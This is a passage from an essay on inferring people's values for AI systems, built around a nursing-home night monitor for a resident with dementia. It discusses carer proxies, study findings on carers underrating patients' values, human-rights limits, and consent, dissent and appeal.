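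Animals raise a similar problem. A robot that learned how to manage livestock only from farm managers might treat the animals worse than the farmhands it replaced did. Designers could give the animals standing and try to infer from their behaviour what they want, but this would require large assumptions about what it is like to be a cow.

The usual solution is a *proxy*, someone who states what another person or creature would want. Designers then have to decide who the proxy should be and how to find out what the proxy thinks. Dementia is a useful case to study because the person could once speak for herself, and often still can, so researchers can compare a likely proxy's answers with her own.

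*Care Values in Dementia* makes this comparison for 228 pairs in the United States, each a person with early-stage dementia or similar symptoms and the family member who gave most of their care. Both rated how important various aspects of everyday care were to the patient, from 1 (not important) to 3 (very important). The researchers analysed four values: autonomy, avoiding being a burden, choosing who helps, and keeping up social relations. They used a statistical method to look for groups of pairs with similar patterns of answers.

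The pairs fell into two groups. In 173 pairs, or about three-quarters, patient and carer largely agreed. In the other 55, the carer underrated the patient's values. The largest gap in this second group was over avoiding being a burden, which patients rated at about 2.6 on average and carers estimated they would rate at about 2.0. Carers also underrated autonomy, but by much less. Even in the first group, carers slightly underrated how much patients wanted to choose who helped them.

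This kind of mistake can come from devotion. A carer who does not realise how much her husband hates being a burden may take over tasks he would rather struggle with himself. If she then filled in a profile on his behalf, an assistant that followed it would offer him more and more help he did not want.

Carers who reported more strain in the relationship were more likely to underrate the patient's values. Each extra point on a four-point strain scale multiplied the odds by about 3.2. A confirmed diagnosis multiplied them by about 3.5, even after the researchers adjusted for the patient's impairment. The researchers suggest that a diagnosis may lead carers to expect decline and so to see the patient's values differently. But they compared the pairs at only one point in time, so misunderstanding could also cause strain.

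A nursing home could not use these factors to pick out unreliable proxies with confidence. The researchers' statistical model classified 77 per cent of pairs correctly, but simply assuming that every carer understood the patient would have been correct for 76 per cent. The model was better at ranking pairs by risk, which could help a home decide whom to talk to first, but it is safer to ask every patient who can still answer.

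The study also had to leave out safety, because changes to the questions left more than half the pairs without data on it. That is a serious gap for anyone designing a monitor. Pieter and Marta disagree mainly about safety, and these results can't show whether carers like Pieter tend to overrate its importance to the patient.

### Past wishes, present signs and proxies

As Marta's dementia gets worse, the home will have to rely more on what she said in the past, how she behaves now, and what Pieter believes she wants, though each can be misleading.

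Her past wishes are the best evidence of what she thought when she could weigh the consequences. Patients can write down some of their wishes in an *advance directive*, a statement about their future care. Directives help doctors decide about treatment, but *Care Values in Dementia* notes that families face a much wider range of everyday decisions. Marta may have written that she does not want to be resuscitated but not mentioned who should follow her down a corridor. When she wrote her directive, she could not know what living with dementia would be like.

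Her present behaviour shows more directly how she experiences her care, but it's harder to interpret. If she pushes the nurse away, she may want to be left alone, be in pain, or not recognise the nurse. A monitor that recorded each push as evidence that she values freedom would repeat the mistake of reading values directly from actions.

Pieter can help with both kinds of evidence. He might know that his mother has always walked when she was worried, which would explain why she is up more often this week. Under the standard of *substituted judgement*, he should choose what Marta would choose, even if he would prefer something else. That is hard when he dreads a phone call about another fall. His fear deserves some consideration, but it belongs in his own profile and isn't evidence about hers.

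The sources can also contradict one another. Suppose Marta wrote ten years ago that she never wanted to trouble the staff, but now calls for the nurse six times a night because she is frightened. Her present distress should count for more, because the decision is about her comfort tonight and following the earlier wish would leave her alone with her fear. Suppose instead that she had kept a religious diet all her life and now reached for a neighbour's plate. The home would have a stronger reason to hold to the diet, because it was a considered and long-held commitment, though not to the point of forcing food on her or letting her go hungry.

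The home can prevent some of these conflicts by starting early. Earlier research cited in *Care Values in Dementia* found that people with early to middle-stage dementia can report their values reliably, and that their answers stay fairly stable. But carers tend to think that the patient's values become less important to her over time. The home could record Marta's profile now, with her reasons and any exceptions, and ask Pieter to fill in separately what he thinks she would say. If he guesses wrong about the walks, they can talk about it while she can still correct him.

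### Human rights as a limit on every profile

Sometimes a profile should not govern even if everyone agrees on it. Suppose Pieter, the nurse and the managers all want the monitor to lock Marta's door at night, and she no longer objects. Most people would still want to know whether the home had the right to lock it.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for human rights in AI*, propose starting the design of AI systems from human rights. They put four values from the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights at the top of the values hierarchy: human dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. Designers then work with stakeholders to turn these into norms and requirements for a particular setting. Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat rights as moral and social values and leave aside how courts have interpreted them, so the resulting requirements can go further than the law.

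The same values can serve as limits that a system applies before it consults any profile, like the energy assistant's minimum thresholds. In the nursing home, the limits might be:

- **Dignity:** the monitor never shows staff live video of a resident undressing.
- **Freedom:** it never locks a resident in.
- **Equality:** it responds equally quickly to residents with and without relatives who complain.
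- **Solidarity:** residents who cannot afford the monitor still get help at night.

Some limits may concern which tasks the home gives to a machine at all. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss a robot that lifts patients out of bed. It can do this safely and at the right speed, but when a human carer does it, carer and patient also get to know each other. That relationship can make the patient more honest about symptoms and more willing to take medication. A profile that compared only speed and comfort might favour the robot without recording the loss of that relationship.

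Applying rights still requires judgement. People who agree about dignity can disagree about the rule on video, just as people who agree about hens' welfare can disagree about the size of a cage. Whoever writes the rules therefore has a good deal of power. Aizenberg and van den Hoven want stakeholders to argue about each step, which spreads that power more widely but doesn't guarantee agreement. They acknowledge that human rights are controversial and that other cultures and political systems may choose different values. They chose the Charter because it is the most widely shared set of such principles among EU member states, which is a weaker reason for using it outside the EU.

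Limits can also conflict. Baum imagines one person who thinks that nobody may pollute excessively, and another who thinks that nobody may be denied the right to drive as they please. If both refuse any compromise, a system that measures the strength of their views will find two opposing views of infinite strength. If it treated both as absolute limits, it would have no permissible action on a road where the second person wants to drive fast.

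Prohibitions on the system's own actions are easier to combine than duties. The monitor can obey both "never lock the door" and "never show live video" by doing neither. But if it must get immediate help to anyone who falls, and two residents fall while only one nurse is working, it can't fully meet its duty to both. Designers should therefore keep absolute limits few and narrow, and specify in advance what happens when duties conflict.

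There is a good case for having a public body set the most important limits. The managers save money on night staff if the doors are locked, and the developer wants to sell to the managers, so neither should be able to remove the rule on its own. A public body can be wrong too, but residents' families can challenge a published rule more easily than a hidden setting.

### Consent, dissent and appeal

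A profile can respect everyone's rights and still have no authority over the people it governs. According to Liscio and colleagues, inferring people's values is legitimate only if they consent to it, have explicit channels for questioning the results, and believe the overall procedure is fair. That belief isn't sufficient, since a friendly interface can make people trust a procedure that ignores them.

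Marta may have consented to monitoring only by signing an admission form that mentions it on page nine. If she would have lost the room by refusing, her signature is weak evidence that she accepts being watched. She could consent more freely if she could refuse the monitor and still get ordinary night care.

Liscio and colleagues draw on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin for a broader idea of consent, which also considers whether an action fits the person's values. This would help if Marta had signed the form without understanding it, because the home would have to ask whether night-time monitoring suits someone who cares so much about freedom. But a company could abuse this idea by inferring a profile from Marta's behaviour, finding that monitoring fits it, and concluding that she would have agreed to the inference. That argument is circular because it relies on the profile she never had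 a chance to accept. So while Marta is able to give permission, consent should require both that permission and a good fit with her values.

*Dissent* means being able to object and have someone respond. Like Amber in the Covid-19 consultation, Marta might dispute any step of value inference, for example by saying that the monitor has misread her walks or that the home has given Pieter too much influence. An online form would be useless to Marta, who is more likely to tell the nurse that she hates the voice. The nurse therefore needs a way to record the complaint, and someone has to act on it.

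The home also shouldn't assume that silence means agreement. Aizenberg and van den Hoven pass on advice from participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help to design it. The advice is that designers should treat silence as a reason to pause and check whether everyone can still speak. A resident who has stopped complaining may have got used to the monitor or given up.

An *appeal* goes further, because someone other than the original decision-maker reconsiders the decision and can overturn it. If Pieter complains to the managers who chose the settings, they are judging their own work. He could instead go to a panel of residents, relatives and an outside member, or to the health authority. The panel would need a record of which profile governed, who had chosen it and which limits applied. The neighbour should be able to appeal too, even if the home never asked for her profile.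 Holding a hearing every time the monitor called the nurse would be impractical, so appeals would mostly concern the rules.

Someone also has to decide when a profile is good enough to use. Liscio and colleagues consider finding a criterion for this a significant research challenge. Until the home has a reliable profile for Marta, the monitor will follow a default that reflects the priorities of whoever wrote it. The home should tell her what the default is and let her change it, within the limits, from the first night.

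Consent to one arrangement does not cover every later version of it. If an update made the monitor call the nurse instead of asking Marta first, the home should ask for her consent again. She may not be able to give it by then, so the home should find out now whom she would trust to decide for her, and whether that person is Pieter.
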